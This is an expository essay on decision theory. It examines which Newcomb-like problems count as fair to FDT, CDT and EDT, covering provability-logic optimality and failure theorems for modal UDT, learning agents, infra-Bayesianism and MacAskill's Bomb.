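Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that the condition is unfinished. Suppose a game punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. The rule mentions only behaviour, and two players who act alike get the same result. Yet Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, can win. Yudkowsky and Soares find this intuitively unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with Carl's in a game where *he* has to act differently from a copy of himself. They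 don't know how to find such a counterpart in general, or whether every problem has one, and at the end of the paper they still want a simple formal criterion.

The footnote matters because the condition, taken literally, allows a problem that FDT is bound to lose. The obvious fix is to exclude problems whose rules mention only acts but still single out an agent's theory. This is hard to do without first deciding which losses are the theory's fault.

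### Beliefs that are accurate for one agent only

The requirement of accurate beliefs undermines one of the main advantages that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for FDT in their abstract, its victory over EDT in the smoking lesion problem. Later in the paper, they say that the problem is "more unfair to EDT than is generally supposed", because an EDT agent living among other EDT agents would be wrong to see smoking as a sign of the lesion. The problem also fails the other half of the condition, because cancer depends on a lesion that the agent was born with, just as the abscesses depend on the gene in Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case. Anyone who applies the condition consistently can't count this victory in FDT's favour.

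Yudkowsky and Soares offer a replacement that doesn't rely on false beliefs. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if there are no termites and she would pay on receiving the letter, or if there are termites and she would not pay. Otherwise it sends no letter. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying proves that her house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying does nothing about termites. If one house in ten has termites, agents who would pay lose an average of $100,900 and agents who would refuse lose an average of $100,000. This is a better case against EDT than the lesion, though an evidentialist can still reply that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who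 refuse lose $1,000,000.

Another of their examples shows that requiring an agent's beliefs to be accurate doesn't determine what it believes. An agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose Eve believes that she nearly always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would mean that a ray had hit her, so she takes the $1, and her belief is true. If somebody tells Carl or Fiona the same thing about themselves, they take the $100 anyway, which makes the belief false. A tester therefore can't make the contest fair by giving every agent the same true beliefs.

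The example is worse for the condition than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Eve might instead believe that she nearly always takes the $100. Taking the $1 would then be a sign of a cosmic ray, so she takes the $100, and this belief is true as well. She earns $99 less than her rivals in the first version and the same as them in the second. Both versions satisfy the requirement, so the tester still has to choose between them.

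### Choices the agent never gets to make

In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent that would take both boxes rarely sees the second one full. It ends up poor because of what it would do if that box were full, which it usually isn't.

Yudkowsky's original condition seems to rule this out. It lets the mechanism refer only to decisions that the agent "does definitely face" at some point. He adds this restriction to answer the worry that a predictor judges people on more than they have done. If the agent is certain to make the decision anyway, the predictor uses no extra information, only the same information earlier. The agent is certain to face the decision in the ordinary Newcomb problem, but not in the transparent version or in the hitchhiker problem, where a traveller whom the driver leaves in the desert never gets to decide whether to pay. Yudkowsky nevertheless wants agents to leave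 the $1,000 behind in the transparent version, and he thinks his ideal agent can handle a hitchhiker problem in which the driver is a perfect predictor.

Schwarz refereed a draft of the FDT paper that defined fairness more broadly. The draft's definition, which he quotes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, allows the outcome to depend on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". This makes the transparent boxes, the hitchhiker and the termite letter fair, though all three are unfair under the 2010 wording. The transparent boxes and the hitchhiker are the standard problems in which FDT does better than both of its rivals. The published paper says only "behavior", but its use of the transparent boxes makes sense only if that includes counterfactual behavior.

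Demski gives a reason to prefer that reading in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction, and that we should score agents on how they deal with the whole construction. What an agent would do on seeing a full box belongs in the score because it affects whether the agent ever sees one. Some constructions fail when the tester tries to put followers of a certain theory through them. Demski thinks this can count in the theory's favour, since following it has made a bad situation impossible.

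This demand is reasonable, because a problem that begins "you are looking at a full box" leaves out how often people end up in that position. But a causalist can accept the demand and still score only the choice in front of the box, just as a driving examiner can know how a candidate got to the test centre without marking the journey. The construction specifies what could be counted, but the two sides still disagree about how much of it should be.

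### Whose behaviour, and what kind of dependence

In Schwarz's example Procreation, the outcome depends on someone else's behaviour. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that children would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would quite possibly not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this problem.

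Whether they do worse overall depends on how we fill in the fathers. Suppose that a life without children is worth 100, a life with children 20 and never existing 0, and that fathers do what their theory recommends 90% of the time. By FDT's reckoning, having children is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and not having them 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it recommends children. CDT recommends against them. The average scores, counting the sons who never exist, are:

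| | Son follows FDT | Son follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Every father followed FDT | 18 | 90 |
| Each father followed his son's theory | 18 | 10 |

The first row fits Schwarz's story. All the sons have the same chance of existing, and after that only their own behaviour matters, so the problem looks fair and FDT loses badly. A defender of FDT can answer that this row singles out FDT, as the game against Fiona's copy does, and that the second row is the proper comparison. But in the second row the CDT agent does badly because of what his father did. That counts as the son's own behaviour only if the agent is a decision function that both men run, an assumption of FDT that supporters of rival theories reject.

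A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story can't be true of a line of fathers who always decide alike, because the first would have had no reason to make himself miserable. The commenter added that if fathers and sons only tend to decide alike, FDT does better because it makes existing more likely. Schwarz replied that he had always meant the second case and could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. Judging by the table, each seems to have been right about a different comparison.

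Schwarz's more general complaint is that "depends" is ambiguous. If it means that the outcome is correlated with behaviour, EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidentialists will say that this is the right standard. If it refers to what would happen if the agent acted differently, causalists will accept the standard but deny that Newcomb's problem meets it, because in their view the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a third reading on which FDT does best in many, though not all, fair problems, but he calls it "tailored to FDT".

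The 2010 condition partly escapes this criticism because it doesn't need a theory of dependence. A tester can check whether agents who act alike have the same chances, without settling what would have happened if they had acted otherwise. In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 whether they follow EDT, FDT or a rule of choosing alphabetically. But this neutral version also counts as fair the game against Fiona's copy and the problem in the first row of the table, where FDT loses. If defenders of the condition add a requirement to exclude these problems, Schwarz's criticism applies again.

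MacAskill thinks it "a pretty weak argument" to say that FDT does best on fair problems without being able to define the class or explain why it is interesting. Another argument in his *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the problem of defining the class more serious, although he aims it at FDT itself. He imagines an inherited condition that makes people likely to take one box and also causes money to be in that box. This is a lesion case, so FDT takes both boxes. If the condition instead works through another person, who looks for it and puts in the money if she finds it, she seems to be a predictor, so FDT presumably takes one box. There could be any number of cases in between, in which this person understands a little more or a little less of what she is doing, and MacAskill finds it implausible that the right choice should flip at some point between them.

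The same series is a problem for the behaviour-only condition. Every predictor works from something other than the act, such as a brain scan, a face or a questionnaire. If a one-boxer has the scan of a typical two-boxer, the predictor leaves his box empty, and he does worse than other one-boxers because of his scan. Only a perfect predictor, or one whose mistakes are purely random, treats people who act alike in the same way. Yudkowsky in effect assumes that the mistakes are random. The idealised version of Newcomb's problem therefore meets the condition, but versions that somebody could actually stage meet it only roughly.

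### The exchange of 2026

The second half of MacAskill's objection, that nobody has explained why the class is interesting, got a direct answer in 2026. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had attacked FDT on the forum LessWrong, partly with a problem called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a being named Omicron offers the agent $1,000 and adds $1,000,000 if the agent *would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem*. CDT agents leave with $1,001,000 and FDT agents with $1,000. This is one of the unfair cases that Yudkowsky and Soares had conceded.

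The reply, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, gives four rules for a fair problem. The agent gets to make decisions, and the predictors can simulate it perfectly. The agent knows everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations it might be in. The predictors can see what the agent does but not which theory it follows. Newcomb's Revenge breaks the third rule, because Omicron has to make the simulated agent believe that it is in an ordinary Newcomb problem. An FDT agent that knew about Omicron would work out the totals for both of its choices:

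| | Simulation takes one box | Simulation takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent leaves the $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Real agent takes the $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

It would take everything on both occasions and do as well as the CDT agent.

The reason given for the last two rules is that no theory can win without them. If predictors may deceive, then for Newcomb's Revenge there is also "Newcomb's Apology", which pays the million to agents who would take one box. If predictors may read theories, one of them can reward CDT and another FDT. The reply adds up the scores:

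| Problem | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A predictor that pays followers of CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A predictor that pays followers of FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If both problems in each mirrored pair get the same weight, they cancel out, and FDT's lead in Newcomb's problem decides the total.

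The cancelling depends on those equal weights, and a tester who expects to meet more Omicrons than apologisers has no reason to use them. It also doesn't show that the remaining problem is fair. A causalist could say that Newcomb's problem has a mirror image too, in which the predictor fills the box for agents it expects to take *both*. But all three theories take both boxes in that version and get $1,001,000, so it doesn't offset CDT's loss in the original. I think the most persuasive thing about FDT's record on such problems is that its followers choose whichever act the predictor rewards, while CDT agents take both boxes either way.

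A reader commenting on the reply points out that the third rule may remove the disagreement between the theories. If the agent knows that it might be the simulation, CDT also recommends one-boxing, for the reason Neal gave. Newcomb's problem would then pass the four rules only in a form on which the theories agree.

The reply's author raised the other difficulty in answer to a question. It concerns an FDT agent that might face either a small Newcomb problem, with stakes of $1 and $1,000, or a version of Newcomb's Revenge, with stakes of $1,000,000 and $1,000,000,000, that depends on what the agent does in the small problem. If the agent cares equally about both, it should take both boxes in the small problem. FDT's answer to a Newcomb problem therefore depends on which other problems the agent might face and how much weight each one has. The author accepts this, which is a large concession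 because the rules were supposed to pick out the fair problems without weighing problems against each other.

Other readers doubted that the argument could rest on the word "fair". One called Newcomb's problem clearly unfair, arguing that usefulness is a causal notion and that the predictor punishes people for taking the more useful option. Another suggested that a problem is fair for EDT if the outcome depends evidentially on the decision, for CDT if it depends causally, and for FDT if it depends logically. A defender of FDT answered that everyone agrees on which outcomes are better, such as having more money or not dying in a desert. The defender was then asked whether this meant the outcome of one decision or of following an algorithm in general.

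### Two verdicts on Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky had described this pattern himself. He calls a problem *action-determined* if its mechanism refers only to acts that the agent has already performed, and he says that CDT is very well suited to such problems. (Eve's apple is an exception, since what happens to her depends only on which pieces she accepts, and following CDT still ruins her.) He then describes an agent called Gloria, who works out the payoff that each decision would bring to anyone who made it and picks the decision with the best one. No agent can beat her on decision-determined problems if she knows those payoffs, but this follows from how he defined her. In a game against her own copy, she couldn't know the payoffs before choosing.

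His argument for the larger class is that every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, so an agent that prepares for predictions loses nothing when nobody is predicting it. This gives an engineer a reason to care about the class, which is part of what MacAskill asked for, but it doesn't give a causalist any reason to think that failing in the additional problems is irrational.

Wells's equal-opportunity condition draws the boundary elsewhere:

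| Problem | Equal opportunity | Behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical box with the million | Unfair | Unfair |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | Fair | Fair |
| Smoking lesion | Fair, if followers of each theory are equally likely to have the lesion | Unfair |
| Newcomb's problem | Unfair | Fair |
| Transparent Newcomb | Unfair | Fair, if hypothetical choices count |

The two conditions give the same result for the Newcomb Coin Toss, where a fair coin toss determines whether the box is filled and the predictor responds only to what the agent will do. EDT does worse than both of its rivals in this game, so it is a more serious problem for evidentialists than the smoking lesion.

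The conditions disagree about Newcomb's problem because they classify the contents of the opaque box differently. Wells treats the million as part of the agent's circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that it results from the agent's own choice, through an accurate prediction, and so is no more a matter of luck than the $1,000. Causalists propose the first classification, which excludes the best-known problem in which CDT agents end up poor. The second classification admits that problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose it, have a theory that takes one box.

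## What has been proved about fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory outperforms all others in every setting, because for any theory one can construct a problem that pays $1,000,000 to every agent except those who follow it. The behaviour-only condition excludes such problems, but every theory is still outperformed on some problem that meets the condition, and only a weaker kind of optimality can be proved.

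### A simulation of somebody else

The trouble first appeared in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), which a user called drnickbone posted on the forum LessWrong. TDT is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's precursor to FDT. The post sets aside a problem called Discrimination, in which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone running TDT. That problem repeats the one-line proof, but the next one looks much fairer.

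The agent faces Newcomb's two boxes. Beforehand, the predictor simulated an agent running TDT on this problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took both. The predictor tells the real agent all this, but not what the simulated agent did.

A TDT agent reasons that the simulation ran its own procedure, so the two choices must match. One-boxing then means $1,000,000 and two-boxing means $1,000, so it takes one box. Anybody else can follow this reasoning, conclude that the opaque box is full, and take both:

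| | If TDT recommends one box | If TDT recommends both |
|---|---|---|
| A TDT agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Another agent can get | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

TDT agents can't earn more than CDT agents whatever their theory recommends, and they earn less if it gives the better advice. The difference can be large, because the transparent box could hold almost as much as the opaque one. Two agents who act alike always get the same amount, and the problem also meets Wells's equal-opportunity condition, since every contestant finds the same full box. An FDT agent would reason as the TDT agent does, so FDT agents also earn less than CDT agents on a problem that meets both conditions.

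In the post's second problem, the agent may take one of ten numbered boxes. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent and put $1,000,000 in the box that agent was least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered one if there was a tie. The least likely of ten boxes can't have a probability above 10%, so a TDT agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability, which earns it $100,000 on average. But then all ten boxes tie, so the money is in box 1, and any other agent can work this out and take it. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's average falls to $10,000, while other agents can still get the full $1,000,000.

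Some readers of the post thought that a TDT agent could avoid losing by differing slightly from the simulated one. Suppose two copies of the program are identical except for a comment that names one Alice and the other Bob. If the predictor says it simulated Alice, Bob knows that he isn't the simulation and can safely take both boxes. Drnickbone saw two difficulties with this. First, programs that consider themselves independent because of such trivial differences may stop cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma. Second, Alice still loses, and Bob loses too in another version of the problem where the predictor simulates him.

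Other readers objected that the agents don't really face the same problem. Everyone except a TDT agent knows that they are not in the simulation, and the TDT agent lacks this information because of what it is, not because of anything it does. This is a good objection, but it's hard to turn into a rule, as a variant in the comments shows. The predictor tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails. Now each theory has the same chance of being the simulated one. The average payoffs to a theory are:

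| | The other theory recommends one box | The other theory recommends both |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Recommend both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT recommends one box and CDT recommends both, so the CDT agent gets $501,000 and the TDT agent $500,000. (The comment gives $500,500 for the CDT agent, but that agent collects the $1,000 however the coin lands.) Another reader replied that CDT is making the mistake but loses less money from it than TDT does. The table supports this, since recommending one box raises a theory's own average by about half a million dollars whatever the other theory does. TDT does as well as it can and still ends up with less than CDT. So even in a problem that treats the theories symmetrically, a theory's followers can fail to end up richest when they could not have done better.

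### The same argument as a theorem

The 2012 post was informal, and several readers doubted that a simulation of a problem that contains its own simulation made sense. The researcher Benja Fallenstein removed the doubt by restating the argument in provability logic. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it is rich enough to describe computer programs and proofs. Provability logic adds a symbol □ to ordinary logic, where □φ means "PA proves φ". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, logicians use it to investigate what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* covers the parts that these results need, which rest on four definitions:

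- An *agent* is a list of sentences A₁, …, Aₘ, exactly one of which is true. Aᵢ means that the agent takes act *i*.
- A *world* is a list of sentences U₁, …, Uₙ, exactly one of which is true. U₁ means that the best outcome occurs, U₂ the second best, and so on.
- A *decision problem* P is a world with a blank where the agent goes.
- A *decision theory* T is an agent with a blank where the world goes. It may mention the world only inside a □.

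The last definition restricts the agent to looking for proofs about the world, which prevents an infinite regress. Newcomb's predictor may run the agent's program to see what it does. If the agent also ran the predictor's program, neither program would ever finish. Given this restriction, a standard theorem guarantees that every theory has exactly one result on every problem.

A problem is *extensional* if agents with the same outputs get the same outcome. In symbols, for any agents *a* and *b*,

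(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

It is *provably* extensional if provability logic can prove this formula. Newcomb's problem qualifies when the predictor simply runs the agent, because its program then uses only the agent's answer.

The failure theorem covers any theory T of this kind with at least two acts and two outcomes. For every such theory, there is a provably extensional problem on which T gets only the second-best outcome, while some other simple theory gets the best. Fallenstein calls these problems "evil". The evil problem for T determines what T would do on that same problem, then gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does the same and the best outcome to any agent that does something else. Logicians call this construction a diagonal argument. The theorem about unique results ensures that there is a definite answer to what T would do.

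*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) gives a version with money. The agent may take one of two boxes. The predictor puts $1,000 in whichever box T would not take. One box is shiny, and the agent would pay $10 for it as an ornament.

| | If T takes the shiny box | If T takes the plain box |
|---|---|---|
| T's followers get | $10 | $0 |
| Agents that take the other box get | $1,000 | $1,010 |

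Agents that follow T take the shiny box because they expect no cash from either box. For anyone else, this is an ordinary choice between $10 and $1,000. Nobody's payoff depends on how they think. But only T's followers have to decide which box they will take in order to work out where the money is, and it is never in the box they decide on.

### How UDT can still be optimal

Fallenstein also proved a positive result about *modal UDT*, a version of updateless decision theory that Vladimir Slepnev had written in provability logic. It works as follows:

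1. Start with the best outcome and go through the acts in order.
2. If the axioms prove "if I take this act, this outcome occurs", take the act and stop.
3. If no act passes, move on to the next-best outcome.
4. If no act passes for any outcome, take act 1.

The theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that if modal UDT searches for proofs from PA plus φ, it gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem.

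In an extensional problem, each act leads to one outcome, whoever takes it. Given a complete list of which act leads to which outcome, the agent can prove that a certain act brings the best available outcome. It can't prove that any act brings a better one. If it did, it would take that act and, since its axioms are true, get an outcome better than the best available, which is impossible. So it takes an act that brings the best available outcome.

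The optimality theorem doesn't contradict the failure theorem, because its axioms are chosen after the problem is fixed. Each choice of axioms makes a different theory, and each theory has its own evil problem that defeats it.

When the version of modal UDT that uses PA alone faces its own evil problem with two acts, it can't prove that either act brings the best outcome. It can prove that act 1 brings the second best, so it takes act 1. Another agent that took act 2 would get the best outcome, but PA is too weak to prove which act the PA version takes. If modal UDT also uses one true axiom, that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, it can prove that the PA version takes act 1, so it takes act 2 and gets the best outcome. This stronger version has a new evil problem, which the PA version did not have.

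The extra axiom adds something because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states as follows: no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency. Further work on modal UDT showed that axioms of this type are enough for every provably extensional problem. Instead of finding a special φ for each problem, a designer can assume that PA does not prove a contradiction, does not prove that PA proves one, and so on, up to a number of steps that depends on the problem.

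That refinement matters because the original proof is a little disappointing, in that its φ already contains the answers the agent needs. Yudkowsky's Gloria had the same advantage, since she knows the outcome of each decision in advance. With the consistency axioms, the agent has to derive the answers from general assumptions about arithmetic.

A third theorem compares modal UDT with a rival theory T. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as T if modal UDT's axioms prove which act T takes and what T gets. T can therefore beat it on such a problem only by acting on something those axioms can't prove. Defenders of UDT take this to mean that theories that win on evil problems do so only because they compute for longer or start with stronger axioms, not because they are better at making decisions. This seems right about the formal cases, but it is less reassuring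 for an engineer, who has to ship one program with one set of axioms.

### Where optimality holds

People working on UDT have found three classes of problem on which agents of this kind are optimal, and they regard the three as basically equivalent:

- **Single-player extensive-form games.** Such a game is a tree in which each branching is either a chance event or a choice, and each branch ends in a payoff. The player may be unable to tell some of the choices apart. The best strategy for the whole tree counts as the solution.
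- **Programs with a halting oracle.** The oracle is an imaginary device that answers correctly whether any given program will ever stop, which no real computer can do in general. An agent that has one can find out whether a proof exists without searching for ever.
- **Formulas of provability logic.** These are the provably extensional problems above, with axioms strong enough for the problem in hand.

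The game trees show how much the choice of problem class can settle in advance. To draw Newcomb's problem as a tree, we include one choice for the predictor's simulation and one for the real agent, and specify that the player can't tell them apart. The same strategy then applies to both, so taking one box is obviously best. A causalist will say that the simulation's choice is part of the predictor's past, not a choice the player makes. We also score a strategy from the root of the tree, using the prior probabilities, which presupposes the updateless standard that is disputed in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem and in Parfit's hitchhiker.

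None of the three classes consists of ordinary programs running on ordinary computers, and nobody in this line of work has found an equivalent class that does. Even within provability logic, the limits are narrow. Suppose two problems each offer two acts, left and right. The first gives the good outcome if and only if *PA proves* that the agent goes left, and the second if and only if PA proves that it goes right. Always going left wins the first problem and always going right wins the second, but no theory of the kind defined above wins both.

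The reason is again Gödel's theorem. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every sentence beginning with □ would be true. A decision theory that mentions the world only inside a □ would then do the same thing in both problems. This argument can be formalized in PA. So if PA proved that the decision theory goes left in one problem and right in the other, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

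These problems are not extensional, because an agent that goes left unprovably gets less than one that goes left provably. The predictor in them reasons about the agent, whereas the predictor in the earlier problems runs a copy of it. Most real prediction is done by reasoning. A lender can judge a borrower, for example, without running a copy of them, and so can the driver in Parfit's desert when he judges his passenger. The optimality theorem covers Newcomb's problem only when the predictor runs the agent, which is the least realistic version.

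### When the agent can outthink the predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem due to the philosopher Gary Drescher, falls outside all three classes. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can reason about it in general terms. The agent can run the predictor and learn its forecast. It then no longer regards the contents of the opaque box as depending on its choice, so it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, which is less than it would have gotten with less computing power.

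*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents Slepnev's formal model alongside a similar case that turns out well. In both, one party searches for proofs in PA without limit. The other searches for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but only up to some large length. ZFC is the stronger system and can prove that whatever PA proves is true.

Suppose first that the agent searches for proofs in ZFC and the predictor searches in PA. The agent can prove that its taking one box is equivalent to PA proving that it will. It concludes that taking one box brings $1,000,000, and it finds no proof that any act brings $1,001,000, so it takes one box. PA can prove this by tracing the program step by step, so the predictor fills the box.

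If the two systems are swapped, the agent reasons in PA and the predictor in ZFC. The predictor's search is limited, so the agent can trace it to the end inside PA. The agent then proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 if the box is full, or $1,000 if it is empty, and takes both in either case. The predictor proves in ZFC that the agent will take both, and leaves the box empty. Because the agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's are consistent, a reader might defend two-boxing as the right response to a predictor the agent has no reason to trust.

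In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box by a simple rule gets the million. An agent that reaches the same decision by a calculation too long for the predictor to follow may find the box empty. The payoff then depends on how the agent thinks, which violates the condition that it depend only on the agent's behaviour. People who want a clean theory have dismissed the problem as unfair for this reason.

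In a bargaining game, a weaker reasoner can win more than a stronger one even when the rules are the same for both. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. A person plays against a UDT agent that can simulate people perfectly. The person can't simulate the agent but knows that it is a good predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so the person gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

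### Learning instead of proof

Another response is to repeat the problem. Suppose the agent and the predictor play Agent Simulates Predictor many times, and both know what happened in earlier rounds. The predictor uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet prove and improves them with feedback. If the agent keeps taking one box, the predictor will learn to expect that, however the agent's program works. In the long run only the agent's policy matters, so the repeated problem looks fair again.

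Repetition doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right thing, however. A simple learner occasionally tries each act to see what it pays. The predictor doesn't foresee its rare experiments with two-boxing, so the box is full and each experiment pays $1,000 more than usual. The learner concludes that two-boxing is better and does it more often. The predictor then comes to expect two-boxing and leaves the box empty, so the learner ends up with $1,000 a round.

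Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse (2021) proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that a value-based reinforcement learning agent, which estimates from experience how much each act is worth, can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only acts that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box is not ratifiable if the predictor responds to the policy, because the box is then full and taking both would pay $1,000 more. They also showed that in some Newcomb-like environments the agent can't settle on any optimal policy.

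*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent that avoids the trap. The agent starts with a finite list of models, each of which predicts the payoff of any strategy. It discards models that wrongly predict the payoffs it actually receives. From the rest, it picks the model with the highest possible payoff and adopts the strategy that achieves it. In Agent Simulates Predictor, always taking one box pays $1,000,000 a round according to the true model, so the agent comes to follow that strategy without any experiments.

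This agent also does badly with the shiny box. It can always check afterwards that the box it didn't take had $1,000 in it, so it keeps switching and takes each box about half the time. It averages about $5 a round. Taking the same box every time, whichever one it was, would have earned about $500 a round. This example refutes a theorem, stated in an earlier paper, that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list.

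In response, the writeup proposes a new condition called "regret-free". Roughly, a problem passes if the agent never wishes that it had been optimising for some other world. The original shiny-box game fails, but it passes if we modify it so that the predictor works against the theory of *whoever is choosing* and everyone gets $0 or $10. The modified game would supply the counterpart that Yudkowsky and Soares could not find for the game against Fiona's copy. But the condition also admits problems that are unfair to theories other than the one under test. If we define it relative to each agent, simple agents can reject problems that seem perfectly fair. In 2018 it was still an open question whether the agent does as well as possible even on regret-free problems.

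Repetition also changes what the theories disagree about. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, taking one box today *causes* later boxes to be fuller, so a CDT agent that cares about later rounds will also take one box.

### Problems an agent can learn

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has developed infra-Bayesianism, the most ambitious theory of this kind. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that it solves Newcomb's problem and similar problems, or at least a very large class of them, "in a way that's completely mathematically formal".

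An ordinary hypothesis about the world gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each decision. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) let a hypothesis give a convex set of distributions instead, one that includes every mixture of its members. The outcome may come from any distribution in the set, even one chosen to hurt the agent based on everything that has happened so far. The agent's hypotheses therefore need to include only a true partial description of the world, not a complete one. Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on the agent's regret, or how far it falls short of the best it could have done. The bounds are not exact, but they fully determine which classes of problem an agent can learn at a power-law rate.

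An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. To apply this to Newcomb's problem, we can let Nature choose the prediction and count any case where the agent proves the prediction wrong as the best possible result. A wrong prediction is then never the worst case. The worst case is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works this out in detail for several Newcomb-like problems, including the termite letter. It replaces probability distributions with "contributions", which can add up to less than 1, and counts the missing part as no loss. It also gives a sufficient condition for the agent's choice to approach the optimal one.

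The important condition here is *pseudocausality*, which roughly means that the outcome can't depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor violates it. The box can be empty every time, so an agent that would have left the $1,000 beside a full box never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. If the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, the agent gets that chance. The probability that a false prediction goes unexposed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, over 100 rounds and about 0.004% over 1,000 rounds. Over a long enough series, the agent is right to leave the $1,000 behind.

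One proposal is to make pseudocausality part of the definition of a fair problem, because no agent can learn from experience how the world responds to things it never does. This is a better defence than most of the other conditions have, since it doesn't appeal to which theory wins. However, an agent designed for pseudocausal problems would have reason to rewrite itself before facing some problems that aren't pseudocausal. The defence also doesn't apply to somebody who will face a predictor only once. Recent work in this line has moved on to reinforcement learning, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) scores agents on their worst case rather than their average wealth.

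Each theorem here establishes how well some kind of program does on some class of problems by some measure, so a causalist can accept all of them without agreeing that a rational agent should care about those classes. Drnickbone had already asked, in the last question of the post, whether an agent is more likely to meet Newcomb's predictor or one of the predictors that simulate somebody else, and no proof can answer that.

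## Whether to judge an agent before or after it sees the evidence

The optimality theorems for UDT score a policy from the start of a problem, before the agent has observed anything. Many philosophers would start later, at the moment of choice, and count only what the agent can still gain or lose. In Newcomb's original problem the two starting points are equivalent, because the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses. In other problems, the best known of which is MacAskill's Bomb, the starting point determines which theory scores best.

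### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent who is the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The Left box is free but contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it burns slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict which box it would take. She put the bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and left the box empty if she expected it to take Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. Nobody will ever predict the agent's behaviour again.

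EDT and CDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and dies. It reasons that if its procedure gave the answer "Left", the simulation would have given the same answer, and there would have been no bomb.

Let D be the sum of money that the agent would consider as bad to lose as burning to death, and suppose that every agent takes Left if the box is empty. The two ways of responding to a visible bomb then score as follows:

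| | Takes Left on seeing the bomb | Takes Right on seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor was right | No bomb, pays nothing | Bomb, pays $100 |
| Predictor was wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Bomb, dies | No bomb, pays nothing |
| Average loss, before the prediction | D / 10²⁴ | Almost exactly $100 |
| Loss, once the bomb is in view | D | $100 |

Judged by the prior probabilities, the policy of taking Left is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. An agent that values its life at $10 million accepts an expected loss of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars to save $100. Once the agent sees the bomb, following the same policy kills the agent.

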